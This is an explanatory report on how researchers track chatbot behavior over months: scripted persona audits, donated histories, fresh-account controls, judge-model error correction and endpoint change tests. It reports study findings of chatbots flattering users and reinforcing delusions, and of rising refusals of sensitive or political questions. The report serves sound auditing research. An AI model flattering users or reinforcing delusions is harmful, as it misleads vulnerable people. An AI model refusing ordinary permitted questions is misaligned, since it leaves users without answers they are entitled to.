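# Sock-puppet audits and donated user data as ways to track long-run chatbot behavior

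## How a chatbot's behavior can change over many sessions

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer people's messages using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. Companies keep changing their chatbots after release, and most chatbots now store information about each user. A chatbot may therefore respond differently after someone has used it for six months than it did at the start. Outside researchers have a few methods for detecting such changes. They can run accounts for invented users, which is called a sock-puppet audit, or ask real users to donate their past conversations.

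Suppose a diver asks ChatGPT in January what she needs to buy for automatic flash on her underwater camera. It gives her a general shopping list and warns that the camera, housing and flash must all match. When she asks again in July, it names her camera and housing, recommends a specific trigger, and adds that the trigger will work with only one of her two flash models. The diver is hypothetical, but the replies come from *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, which uses them to compare answers to the same question without and with memory.

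OpenAI knew which condition it had switched on, but the diver would have to guess what had changed. The company may have introduced a better model in the spring. The chatbot may have saved details of her equipment from six months of conversations about diving. Or she may have learned the vocabulary by July and got a more exact answer because she asked a more exact question.

Behavioral drift is a lasting change in how a deployed chatbot responds to comparable messages. Provider change is drift that the company causes by introducing a new model, system prompt (the standing instructions that the company places before every conversation), filter or rule for routing messages between models. Context accumulation is drift for one user, caused by the history and memory that the chatbot holds about that user. User change is a change in what people ask or how they ask it. It is not drift, because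 the messages are no longer comparable, but it can look just like drift in old transcripts.

The causes can also overlap. OpenAI's replacement of its memory system in June 2026 counts as a provider change because the company made it, but the effects would show mainly in accounts that already had a history. A researcher who compared new accounts before and after the switch might have noticed nothing.

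A chatbot's behavior can also change within a single conversation. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas through conversations of 20 turns. With the GPT-4o model, ChatGPT's suggestions to seek outside help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined. With GPT-5, they increased and peaked near the end. The researchers used temporary chats, so nothing carried over between conversations. Comparing the third message of a January chat with the fortieth message of a July chat would confuse this effect with long-run drift.

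### What the chat interface adds to the model

Most researchers test chatbots through an API, which lets a program send text to a model and get text back. The apps and websites that ordinary people use also put a system prompt before the user's message, and may add stored facts about the user and passages retrieved from old chats. A router can then choose which of several models receives the combined text, and filters can block the message or the reply. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's router moves especially sensitive conversations to models that reason at greater length, and that outsiders cannot test this at scale through the API.

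An API call leaves out most of these layers. Unless the researcher supplies them, the model receives no memory or old chats, and its system prompt may differ from the one in the app. This makes the test cheap and easy to repeat, and it isolates the model. But a monthly API test would catch a new model, could miss a new filter, and would never detect context accumulation. The omission matters in practice, since Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) found in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* that identical questions drew different replies from a memoryless API and from users' own accounts.

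### How memory works in the main products

ChatGPT's memory has had three designs since its launch in April 2024. At first, ChatGPT kept a list of notes, mostly when a user told it to remember something. From April 2025, a background process also drew on past chats. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a rebuilt version of that process, which combines material from many conversations and revises it over time, so the context behind a reply can change even when the user types nothing. For example, a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one.

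According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users can read a summary of stored information, and a list of sources may appear below a reply. OpenAI warns that neither is complete, so a research participant who shares her memory summary does not give researchers everything that shaped her replies. An auditor who wants a blank starting point can open a temporary chat and choose to run it without personalization. However, OpenAI may still make limited use of safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations, which could affect tests of replies about self-harm.

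Claude's memory has changed at least as much. In September 2025 Willison, who writes a software blog, recorded that Claude began every conversation blank and searched old chats only on request. A later version summarized the user's chats every 24 hours. Claude now saves individual topics during the conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists this as the default on personal plans, with search of past chats as an extra for paying users. By default the memory leaves out health, ethnicity, religion, politics and similar subjects, so Claude would save less about an invented user whose story is about illness than about one whose story is about work.

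Google says it personalizes Gemini using past chats, the user's instructions and connected services such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. As of March 2026, it offered the connected services to adult subscribers in the United States, who had to opt in. The use of past chats is on by default where Google has introduced it. Official lists of which users have a feature are not fully reliable, so an auditor has to check each account and each device. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported that a new page for reviewing Gemini's memory, officially for paying users in the United States, also worked on a free account abroad, in a browser but not in the mobile app.

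Personalization from chat history came later to Microsoft 365 Copilot. In *MC1158329*, a notice to administrators, Microsoft scheduled the feature's general release for mid-September to late October 2026. A study of Copilot that ran from that summer to that winter would span the release, and its participants would not all get the feature on the same day.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Public argument about drift began in earnest in 2023, when many users became convinced that GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered both versions through its API as dated snapshots. The final paper covers eight tasks, and the results for GPT-4 include these:

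| What the researchers measured in GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Sensitive questions that got a direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-survey questions that got an answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programs that ran exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Programs that passed once extra text was gone | 52.0% | 70.0% |

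GPT-3.5 sometimes changed in the opposite direction, and its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Between March and June, 27% of its answers to the opinion survey changed. To see how much of this was chance, Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice and found disagreement of 2.8% and 7.0% between runs. Without such a baseline, the ordinary variation between a language model's runs can be mistaken for drift.

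The first version of the paper, in July 2023, led to headlines about ChatGPT getting dumber. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the paper had shown a change in behavior, which many readers mistook for a loss of capability. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, while behavior is what it does with the prompt it is given. Companies regularly fine-tune their models, giving them further, cheaper rounds of training, which can change a model's behavior without removing the capability.

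The programming result supports the objection. In June GPT-4 wrapped its programs in formatting marks, and the test counted the wrapped programs as failures. With the marks removed, the June version did better than the March version (last row of the table).

The prime-number result is harder to settle. In the first version of the paper, every number on the test was prime, and Chen and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that neither model could do the task, because the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". The final paper mixes primes and composites in equal parts. A model that always answered "prime" would score 50% on that mixture, but the March model scored 84%, so it wasn't just giving the same answer every time. The results probably differ because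 Narayanan and Kapoor had removed all numbers with a factor below 30, while the final paper kept them, and a number that ends in 0 or 5 is easy to recognize as composite. The June model clearly stopped showing its work. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4.

The study therefore shows that the models' behavior changed, with much of the change in how closely GPT-4 followed instructions about format and showing its work, but it doesn't show that the models got worse overall. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou called it "very difficult to say, in general" whether they were getting better or worse. The study could detect only changes made by the provider, because it tested the models through the API, without memory or users.

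It also compared versions that OpenAI had labeled as different, but outsiders do not always have such labels. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues repeated a test that another project had run in August on the API version of GPT-5, which OpenAI still offered under the same name. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much negative behavior, such as flattery and support for delusions, as positive behavior. By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o gave similar results on both dates, which makes a flaw in the procedure a less likely explanation. Each run had only 14 conversations, so the ratios are rough, but a reversal of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

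### Who writes the messages and who records the replies

The company could answer many of these questions from its own records. It knows when it replaced a model or edited a system prompt, and it has the conversations and the memory the chatbot used in them. It also decides what to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have released reports on how people use their chatbots, which independent evaluators "must take at face value", according to Kirgis and colleagues. Wang and colleagues have asked companies to give researchers anonymized or synthetic user profiles and to explain how personalization works. Without that access, outsiders have four ways to get evidence.

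In a sock-puppet audit, also called a scripted persona audit, researchers open accounts for invented users and control what those users write. They may write every message in advance or leave the wording to a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The researchers record the chatbot's replies themselves.

A donated history contains conversations that a real person had with the chatbot for her own reasons. The company stores them as part of its service. She later exports them and gives the file to researchers, who had no influence on the conversations or how they were stored.

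Members of a logging panel also write their own messages, but they agree beforehand to let software, such as a browser extension, record each exchange as it happens. The researchers therefore choose what to record and when to start, but not what people ask.

In surveys, interviews and complaints, users describe how a chatbot's replies have changed. These reports require no transcript and rely on what users remember.

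These approaches are older than chatbots. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, begin with SABRE, an airline reservation system that American Airlines owned and tilted toward its own flights. Travel agents and competitors noticed the pattern on their screens, and in 1984 regulators required disclosure of the ranking rules. For modern platforms the authors proposed five kinds of audit, modeled on experiments in which researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names. The work on chatbots fits their scheme fairly well:

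| Audit type | Who acts on the platform | Counterpart for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Nobody; researchers read the program | Inspection of the model and its system prompt |
| Noninvasive user audit | Real users, for their own purposes | Donated histories, logging panels, users' reports |
| Scraping audit | A script that does not pose as a user | The API tests of Chen and colleagues |
| Sock puppet audit | Programs that pose as users | Scripted persona audits |
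| Crowdsourced audit | Recruited people who follow instructions | The study by Wang and colleagues, whose participants pasted set questions into their own accounts |

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that code alone would reveal much, because an algorithm's behavior depends on the data it receives. For a chatbot with memory, those data include each user's past. The noninvasive audit lacks experimental control, so if one group of users gets worse results, the cause could be the platform or the users. Sandvig and colleagues worried more about surveys that rely on self-reports, because people misremember and slant their answers, and they suggested that browser plug-ins and other automatic recording would reduce the problem. Sock puppets give researchers control and let them assign traits that real people hesitate to discuss, such as HIV status, but researchers must use deception and risk legal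 trouble.

They preferred the crowdsourced audit because a paid human tester is less likely than a program to break a platform's rules. That preference made sense for search engines, where a tester can run a query and leave. To track how context accumulates in a chatbot, a tester would have to either use her own account, which already contains her history, or maintain an invented persona for months. Kirgis and colleagues used a compromise for single conversations, in which a language model wrote the user's side and research assistants pasted it into ChatGPT by hand.

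## Separating a change in the chatbot from a change in its users

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot has started to flatter people more. She sends it messages, counts the replies that contain flattery and gets a percentage. She can treat that percentage as a sum of four parts:

measured behavior = date effect + history effect + message effect + noise

When the provider changes the chatbot, the date effect changes, and all users share that effect on a given day. The history effect changes as context accumulates, and it differs from user to user. The message effect changes when users change what they send. Noise is the variation that remains among replies to the same message sent from the same account on the same day.

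Researchers can measure noise by running each prompt twice. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this every day with several chatbots. The scores differed more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day. The study attributes this to the order of the questions, which was shuffled each day. News is an unlikely cause because most of the events were months or years old. Researchers who send a probe, a fixed message repeated at set times, therefore have to keep its order and surrounding context the same, as well as its wording.

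### Why following one account is not enough

Suppose a researcher opens an account in January and uses it to send a chatbot the same messages every month. Flattery rises steadily from 10% of replies in January to 30% in June, or 4 points a month. The message effect cannot explain the rise, because the messages never change. But the account also gets a month older each month. The company's changes might add 4 points a month and the account's history nothing, or the other way round. The company's changes could even add 6 points a month while the history takes away 2. All of these explanations fit the data perfectly, and more probes of the same account would not show which is right.

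Opening accounts in different months helps somewhat. In June, an account from January is five months old and an account from April is two months old, so the researcher can compare different ages on one date. However, the accounts also differ in start date, which may itself matter. People who signed up early may differ from people who signed up late, and an old account may hold notes from a memory system that the company has since replaced. Because start date plus age equals the current date, the researcher can't change one of the three without changing at least one of the others.

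Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) illustrates it with American voters. Suppose the whole population becomes 1 point more Democratic every year, each person becomes 1 point more Republican with each year of age, and each birth cohort is 1 point more Republican than the last. These trends cancel exactly, so a survey would show no change. No statistical method can distinguish this case from one with no trends unless it uses assumptions from outside the data.

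The problem is limited to steady trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that researchers can still estimate bends and other departures from a straight line. If flattery jumps on the same day in accounts of many different ages, the company is the likely cause. A slow rise, which context accumulation would probably produce, is harder to attribute.

### The fresh-account control

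The remedy is to open a new account in June and send it the same probe on the same day as the old one. This is a fresh-account control. Suppose the new account gets flattery in 22% of replies:

| Account | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| New on that date | 10% | 22% |
| Opened in January | 10% | 30% |

The two new accounts have no history, so the 12-point difference between them comes from the provider's changes to the chatbot. The two June accounts use the same version of the chatbot, so the 8-point difference between them comes from accumulated context. Together these differences make up the 20-point rise. The calculation assumes that an account's start date has no effect of its own, which is easier to defend for invented users with identical scripts than for real people.

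It also assumes that the two effects add, and they may not. The table has no figure for the January chatbot with five months of history, because nobody could have observed that combination in January. Suppose such an account would have received flattery in 12% of replies. The history would then add 2 points under the old version and 8 under the new one, and the provider change would add 12 points for a new user and 18 for an established one. Six of the 20 points would occur only when both causes were present, so assigning them to either one would be arbitrary.

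A new memory system could produce this result, since it mainly affects accounts that already have a history. Researchers using the subtraction would then count its effect as context accumulation, although the company caused it. Percentages also cannot exceed 100, so a chatbot that already flatters new users 95% of the time has little room for a history effect. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) calls it a conceptual error to assume that such effects are independent and additive. For chatbots, it seems reasonable to take the more modest position that the 8 points are a sound estimate of what the history does under the June version, and the 12 points are a sound estimate of what changed for new users. Only the claim that the two estimates divide up the total depends on additivity.

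If the January version is still available through the API, researchers can try to fill the gap with a replay test, in which they put the recorded history into the model's context and measure its next replies. The recorded history only approximates what the app's memory would have supplied.

Each fresh account can also be used only once, because it is no longer fresh after it receives a probe. On the old account, the chatbot may remember that the user keeps asking the same question. Companies release features to some accounts before others, so a single new account may have a different version of the chatbot from the old one. Using several accounts of each kind, all with the same plan, region and device, is safer.

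### When real users choose the messages

Real users send different messages from month to month, so the share of replies that contain flattery can change even when the chatbot does not. Suppose a chatbot flatters people in 40% of its replies to emotional messages and 10% of its replies to everything else, and that neither rate changes. A user whose messages are 20% emotional in January will get flattery in 16% of replies. If 60% of her messages are emotional in June, she will get it in 28%.

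Researchers can correct for this by sorting messages into types and recalculating the June figure with the January mix, which here gives 16% again. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applied this check to four weeks of conversations with AI companions. The share of replies in one category had fallen by 6.2 points. The decline was 6.3 points when the mix of user message types was held at its first-week values, so a change in that mix could not explain it.

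The check would miss changes within a category, such as users disclosing more as the weeks pass. The study found one such change, a rise in content close to vulnerability from 3.0% to 4.3% within one type of message, but it was in the wrong direction to explain the decline. Holding the mix fixed also does not separate the effect of the date from the effect of a user's history, since every user's account gets older as the study goes on.

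### Errors in scoring

Few teams can read thousands of replies, so many use a judge model, a language model that labels or scores conversations. Its mistakes can make a real change look smaller than it is, or make it look as if something changed when nothing did.

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. Sensitivity is the share of truly flattering replies that it labels as flattering. Specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as not flattering. If the true rate of flattery is *r*, the judge finds sensitivity × *r* of it and adds false alarms equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*). Adding the two and rearranging gives:

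measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *r* + (1 − specificity)

With both numbers at 0.83, the factor in front of *r* is 0.66 and the constant is 0.17. True rates of 30% and 60% then appear as 37% and 57%. The constant is the same on both dates, so it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, and a true rise of 30 points appears as 0.66 × 30, or about 20. The factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses at random, which would show no change however much the true rate changed.

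Solving the equation for *r* corrects the measured rate by adding specificity − 1 and dividing the sum by the factor. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for judge models and supply a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. That uncertainty can be large, because sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from a hand-labeled sample of replies. With 100 flattering and 100 other replies in that sample, the interval around a true rate of 30% would extend more than 8 points each way for the judge in this example, however many replies it scored.

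The correction also requires the judge to be equally accurate on both dates. If a new version of a chatbot flatters more subtly, the judge may miss more of it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind when one judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The factor was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Using a single correction for both could even produce a confident estimate that ranked the two models in the wrong order. Teams studying drift should therefore hand-label replies from both the beginning and the end of the period.

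Replacing the judge midway is worse, because it can make the chatbot seem more flattering when it hasn't changed. Suppose the true rate of flattery stays at 30%, but in April the team switches to a judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.75. The measured rate rises from 37% to 46%.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three models score the same stored research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. No correction can fix that, because identical scores don't show which proposals are better. Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before relying on it.

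A team with stored replies can simply score all of them again with one judge at the end. Continuous monitoring does not allow this, so *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a set of human-labeled examples and having the current judge re-score some of them at regular intervals. The examples never change, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 examples and frequent re-scoring, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 examples and less frequent re-scoring, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

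### How many replies, and from how many accounts

In the example, the fresh account got flattery in 22% of replies and the old account in 30%. With 100 replies from each, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 470 replies from each account. Published work often omits this calculation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several drift studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues, and notes that none of them states the resolution of its measurement. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a study found "no change" because the chatbot was stable or because the sample was too small to detect a change.

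Measuring rare behaviors takes far more data. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in none of 300 test replies. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence. The rule gives 3/*n* because at that rate, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in *n* replies. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 replies with no cases.

Judge errors also matter more here. If a behavior occurs in 0.5% of replies and the judge has 99% specificity and 90% sensitivity, it will flag about 1.4% of replies, and more than two-thirds of those flags will be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) therefore devotes most of its checking to replies without the behavior, because it takes many of them to estimate a small false-alarm rate precisely.

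These calculations assume independent observations, but 1,000 messages from one user are not independent, because she has her own topics and style and the chatbot uses the same memory each time. Suppose the replies to any one user have a correlation of 0.05 with each other. The standard formula divides the number of replies, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.05, so her 1,000 replies would carry as much information about users in general as about 20 independent ones, and that figure would never exceed 20 however many replies she had. Ten replies each from 100 users would be worth about 690. Comparing a user's later replies with her own earlier ones removes the effect of her stable habits, but it still shows only how the chatbot changed for her.

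The same applies to invented users. A team that follows one old account and one new account has a sample of one of each, however many probes it sends. Asking a judge model about the same reply several times also adds little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by one judge. Using the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised the weakest judge's accuracy on one test from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

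Frequent checking is another problem because it makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only for a single look at the data. When Li simulated the common practice of repeating such a test after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A team that plans to check every week should use a test designed for repeated looks or set the dates of its comparisons in advance.

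### Testing whether the model is still the same

A researcher who only wants to know whether the provider has changed the model can test whether its replies as a whole still follow the same distribution, without choosing a specific behavior to measure, such as flattery. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for API endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models.

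The tester collects replies to the same prompts from a reference and from the endpoint under test. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the reference can be a copy that the tester trusts. To look for drift, it can be the same endpoint at an earlier date. The test pairs replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if tokens are unavailable. The test statistic is the sum of the average counts within each set, minus twice the average count between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, replies from different sets should match in about as many positions as replies from the same set, so the statistic should be close to zero.

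To decide how large a value indicates a difference, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate the value each time. If the original value is larger than nearly all of the recalculated ones, she concludes that the distributions differ.

In simulations with about 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught about three out of four altered models. The alterations included compression and hidden watermarks. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, some by as much as an entirely different model would. The test was weak at detecting a small reduction in numerical precision, and it had only about 75% power to distinguish some closely related Llama models. When it does detect a difference,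 it doesn't show whether the replies got better or worse.

Later methods are cheaper and can run continuously. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities give more information than the chosen token alone. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed the details of a change. The method would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for model equality testing at the same frequency. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace returned these probabilities, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

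*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for access to probabilities. The method uses prompts for which a model gives two first tokens almost equal probability, because even a tiny change to the model will then change which one it outputs. To find these prompts, the researchers send many random prompts three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keep those that get more than one answer. The paper also shows why outside monitoring is useful. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before the company detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

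The newest test, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), asks models to choose from short lists of options such as numbers, letters or colors. The 16 current models tested differed in which options they chose most often, so asking five questions 50 times each was enough to distinguish nearly every pair. Each audit cost less than 5 cents for the four models priced. However, changing the system prompt could make the test report a mismatch even when the model was the same. For GPT-6 Sol, every large change to the setup caused this error in every audit.

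For someone testing a chatbot app, that sensitivity is partly an advantage, because a new system prompt is also a change by the provider. The tester would have to use fresh accounts, since stored information about a user could also shift the answers. She would need another way to separate the causes to learn which layer had changed.

Such tests are needed even when the model's name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model's behavior had changed even though Anthropic documents the model as a fixed snapshot. One component of the measured bias had halved while another had not changed, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

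### What each method holds fixed

Outsiders cannot stop a company from changing its chatbot, so no method holds the date effect fixed over time. Researchers can only cancel it by comparing accounts on the same day. The methods differ more in how they treat the other terms:

| Method | Date effect | History effect | Message effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted persona audit | Varies, but fresh accounts can measure it | Researchers control what enters the history, but not what the chatbot stores | Fixed for prewritten messages; can vary with a user simulator |
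| Donated history | Varies; dated messages help locate jumps | Varies, and is only partly visible | Varies; researchers can hold the mix of types fixed afterward |
| Logging panel | Varies; members' replies on the same day share it, unless a rollout is uneven | Varies between members and over time | Varies, unless members also send a probe |
| Users' own reports | Varies | Varies | Varies, usually without a record of the messages |

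None of the methods removes noise. Researchers can measure it in a scripted audit by repeating a probe on the same day, and they can do the same in a logging panel if its members agree to send the probes. Donated histories rarely contain the same message twice, so researchers must estimate the noise from how much the chatbot's replies vary across similar messages and users.

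## Scripted persona audits

In scripted persona audits, researchers can send a chatbot the same messages in March and in June, which real users rarely do, and run as many copies of one simulated user as their budget allows. But the results depend on how well the researchers design that user.

### How an audit works

Researchers begin by writing the persona, a description of who the user is, what she wants from the chatbot and how she writes. If the persona is a 41-year-old nurse who plans to open a bakery, testing whether her age affects the chatbot's responses requires a second persona that differs only in age. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes comparisons of this kind. Most personas combine several traits. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), who tested 20 language models with simulated users in *PersonaChatBench*, warn that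 comparing such personas does not isolate the effect of any one trait.

A persona also needs unusual details. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave invented users uncommon personal facts before auditing the memory of five commercial chatbots. When a chatbot repeated one of these facts, they could tell it came from the account, not the model's general knowledge.

Each persona then gets an account, preferably several with the same settings and features. Opening accounts for invented people may break the company's rules.

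The account then needs a conversation history. The persona can state facts about herself directly, but people often reveal such facts while asking for something else. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built such indirect histories for 50 simulated users to test how much information memory software retains. For each trait, the researchers generated an ordinary request on a related topic. A checker that saw only the request rejected or rewrote it if it revealed the trait. The nurse, for example, could ask for help choosing between two ovens and reveal her dislike of debt only when the chatbot suggested paying in installments.

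Small differences in wording can change what a chatbot stores. Jarin and colleagues compared ordinary chats with chats where the user pasted text containing cues such as "remember". The cues increased the personal information in memory by 25% for Microsoft's Copilot and 15% for Claude. If one group's scripts contain more of these cues than another's, the groups' stored memories will differ for a reason unrelated to the persona.

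Researchers should also check that the history reached the chatbot's memory. Otherwise, they could conclude that history has no effect when the chatbot never received it. They can read the account's memory page, but Jarin and colleagues found that users could see about 20% less than the chatbots had stored. Researchers should also check the transcripts. When software failed to retain a trait, Ma and colleagues checked whether the simulated user had ever revealed it, because sometimes the topic came up and the user didn't elaborate.

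The sessions run on a fixed schedule. Some should add nothing to memory, since real users also make small talk and ask for clarification. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) includes such neutral sessions in its simulations of weeks or months of use, and records the memory before and after every session. An auditor can approximate that record by saving the memory page at the same points.

Researchers send the probes to the accounts on set dates, each in a new chat and always in the same order. One probe for the nurse could be a short business plan with an obvious flaw and a request for an opinion. The message also has to make sense from a stranger, because fresh accounts receive it on the same day as a control. An old account with its memory deleted is a poor substitute for a fresh one, because Jarin and colleagues could still extract some personal details from all five chatbots after complete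 deletion. Researchers can add another control group with equally long histories that never mention the bakery, to separate the effect of what the nurse said from the effect of heavy use.

After collecting all the replies, the researchers shuffle them, hide the dates and account types, and score them with a single judge. They also label a sample from each date by hand.

### A twelve-week schedule

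Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot becomes more flattering toward the nurse over twelve weeks. Because the chatbot might remember earlier probes, the team opens 30 copies of her account and probes each copy on only one date:

| Date | Accounts with a history | Fresh accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Start of week 1 | Open 30 and begin three sessions a week | Open 10, probe them and retire them |
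| End of week 4 | Probe 10 and retire them; 20 continue | Open 10, probe them and retire them |
| End of week 8 | Probe 10 and retire them; 10 continue | Open 10, probe them and retire them |
| End of week 12 | Probe the last 10 | Open 10 and probe them |

Two of the weekly sessions are about the nurse's life and plans, and one is neutral. Each probed account gets ten fixed messages. The team runs 720 sessions, uses 70 accounts and collects 700 replies to probes. This workload is realistic, since Jarin and colleagues ran 732 sessions on each chatbot they tested.

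The fresh groups track changes made by the provider, and the three gaps between old and fresh accounts show roughly whether the history's effect keeps growing or levels off. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study of people who used a chatbot over time, relies on earlier research suggesting that curved patterns, such as leveling off, take at least four weeks to emerge.

The schedule can detect only large effects. Each group supplies 100 replies, equivalent to about 69 independent replies at the correlation of 0.05 used earlier. The team would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in flattery rates between 22% and about 43%. For the same chance of detecting a difference between 22% and 30%, it would need about 68 accounts in each group instead of 10.

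Monthly probes can also make a brief change look like a lasting one. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, describe their AI Watchman project, which sends language models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025 it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion, but the rate returned to its earlier level a week later. A team whose week-8 probes fell in that week would have recorded a change that disappeared well before its next probes in week 12. Spreading the probes over several days, or adding a few new accounts each week, would reduce this risk.

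### The Princeton audit of ChatGPT

Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton audited single conversations, so their study covers only part of this procedure, but it shows how much the results depend on where researchers send the messages. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using the same 14 openings to test both GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both ChatGPT's chat interface and the API. In five openings the user showed signs of mania or psychosis, and in five the user explored conspiracy theories. The other four contained looser speculation about science, AI and similar subjects. Kimi K2, an openly available language model, wrote the user's messages.

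Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for four negative behaviors, such as sycophancy (excessive praise or agreement) and reinforcing delusions, and four positive ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total per reply:

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, chat interface | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, chat interface |
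|---|---|---|---|---|
| All negative behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All positive behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API, where its score for suggesting outside help was one-fortieth of its score in the chat interface. For GPT-5, the differences were smaller and in the opposite direction. Its positive score was 1.8 points lower in the chat interface, but this difference could be due to chance, because its standard error is about 1.0 if we treat the two sets of conversations as independent.

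This gap affects measurements of drift. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, positive behavior increased about 17-fold in the API but by only about a third in the chat interface, which most people use. Negative behavior fell sharply in both.

Conversation length also mattered. GPT-4o initially showed more delusion reinforcement and escalation in the API than in the chat interface, but the two had converged after turn 15, so a five-turn test would have exaggerated the difference.

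The API conversations also supplied the October data for the comparison in which GPT-5's behavior had reversed since August 2025. The August data came from Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark with the same openings. The same dated version of GPT-5 graded both sets, so a change of judge can't explain the reversal. The API name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", refers to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI can replace the model without changing the name.

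The graders agreed only moderately. The two assistants' scores had a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviors. The correlation was 0.68 for suggesting outside help, but only 0.21 for sycophancy and 0.09 for harmful advice. Each assistant agreed somewhat more with GPT-5 than with the other, with correlations of about 0.5. The main findings were the same with each grader, but small changes in sycophancy would be hard to detect with such inconsistent scores. A team planning a longer audit might do better to score something concrete, such as whether a reply recommends a helpline.

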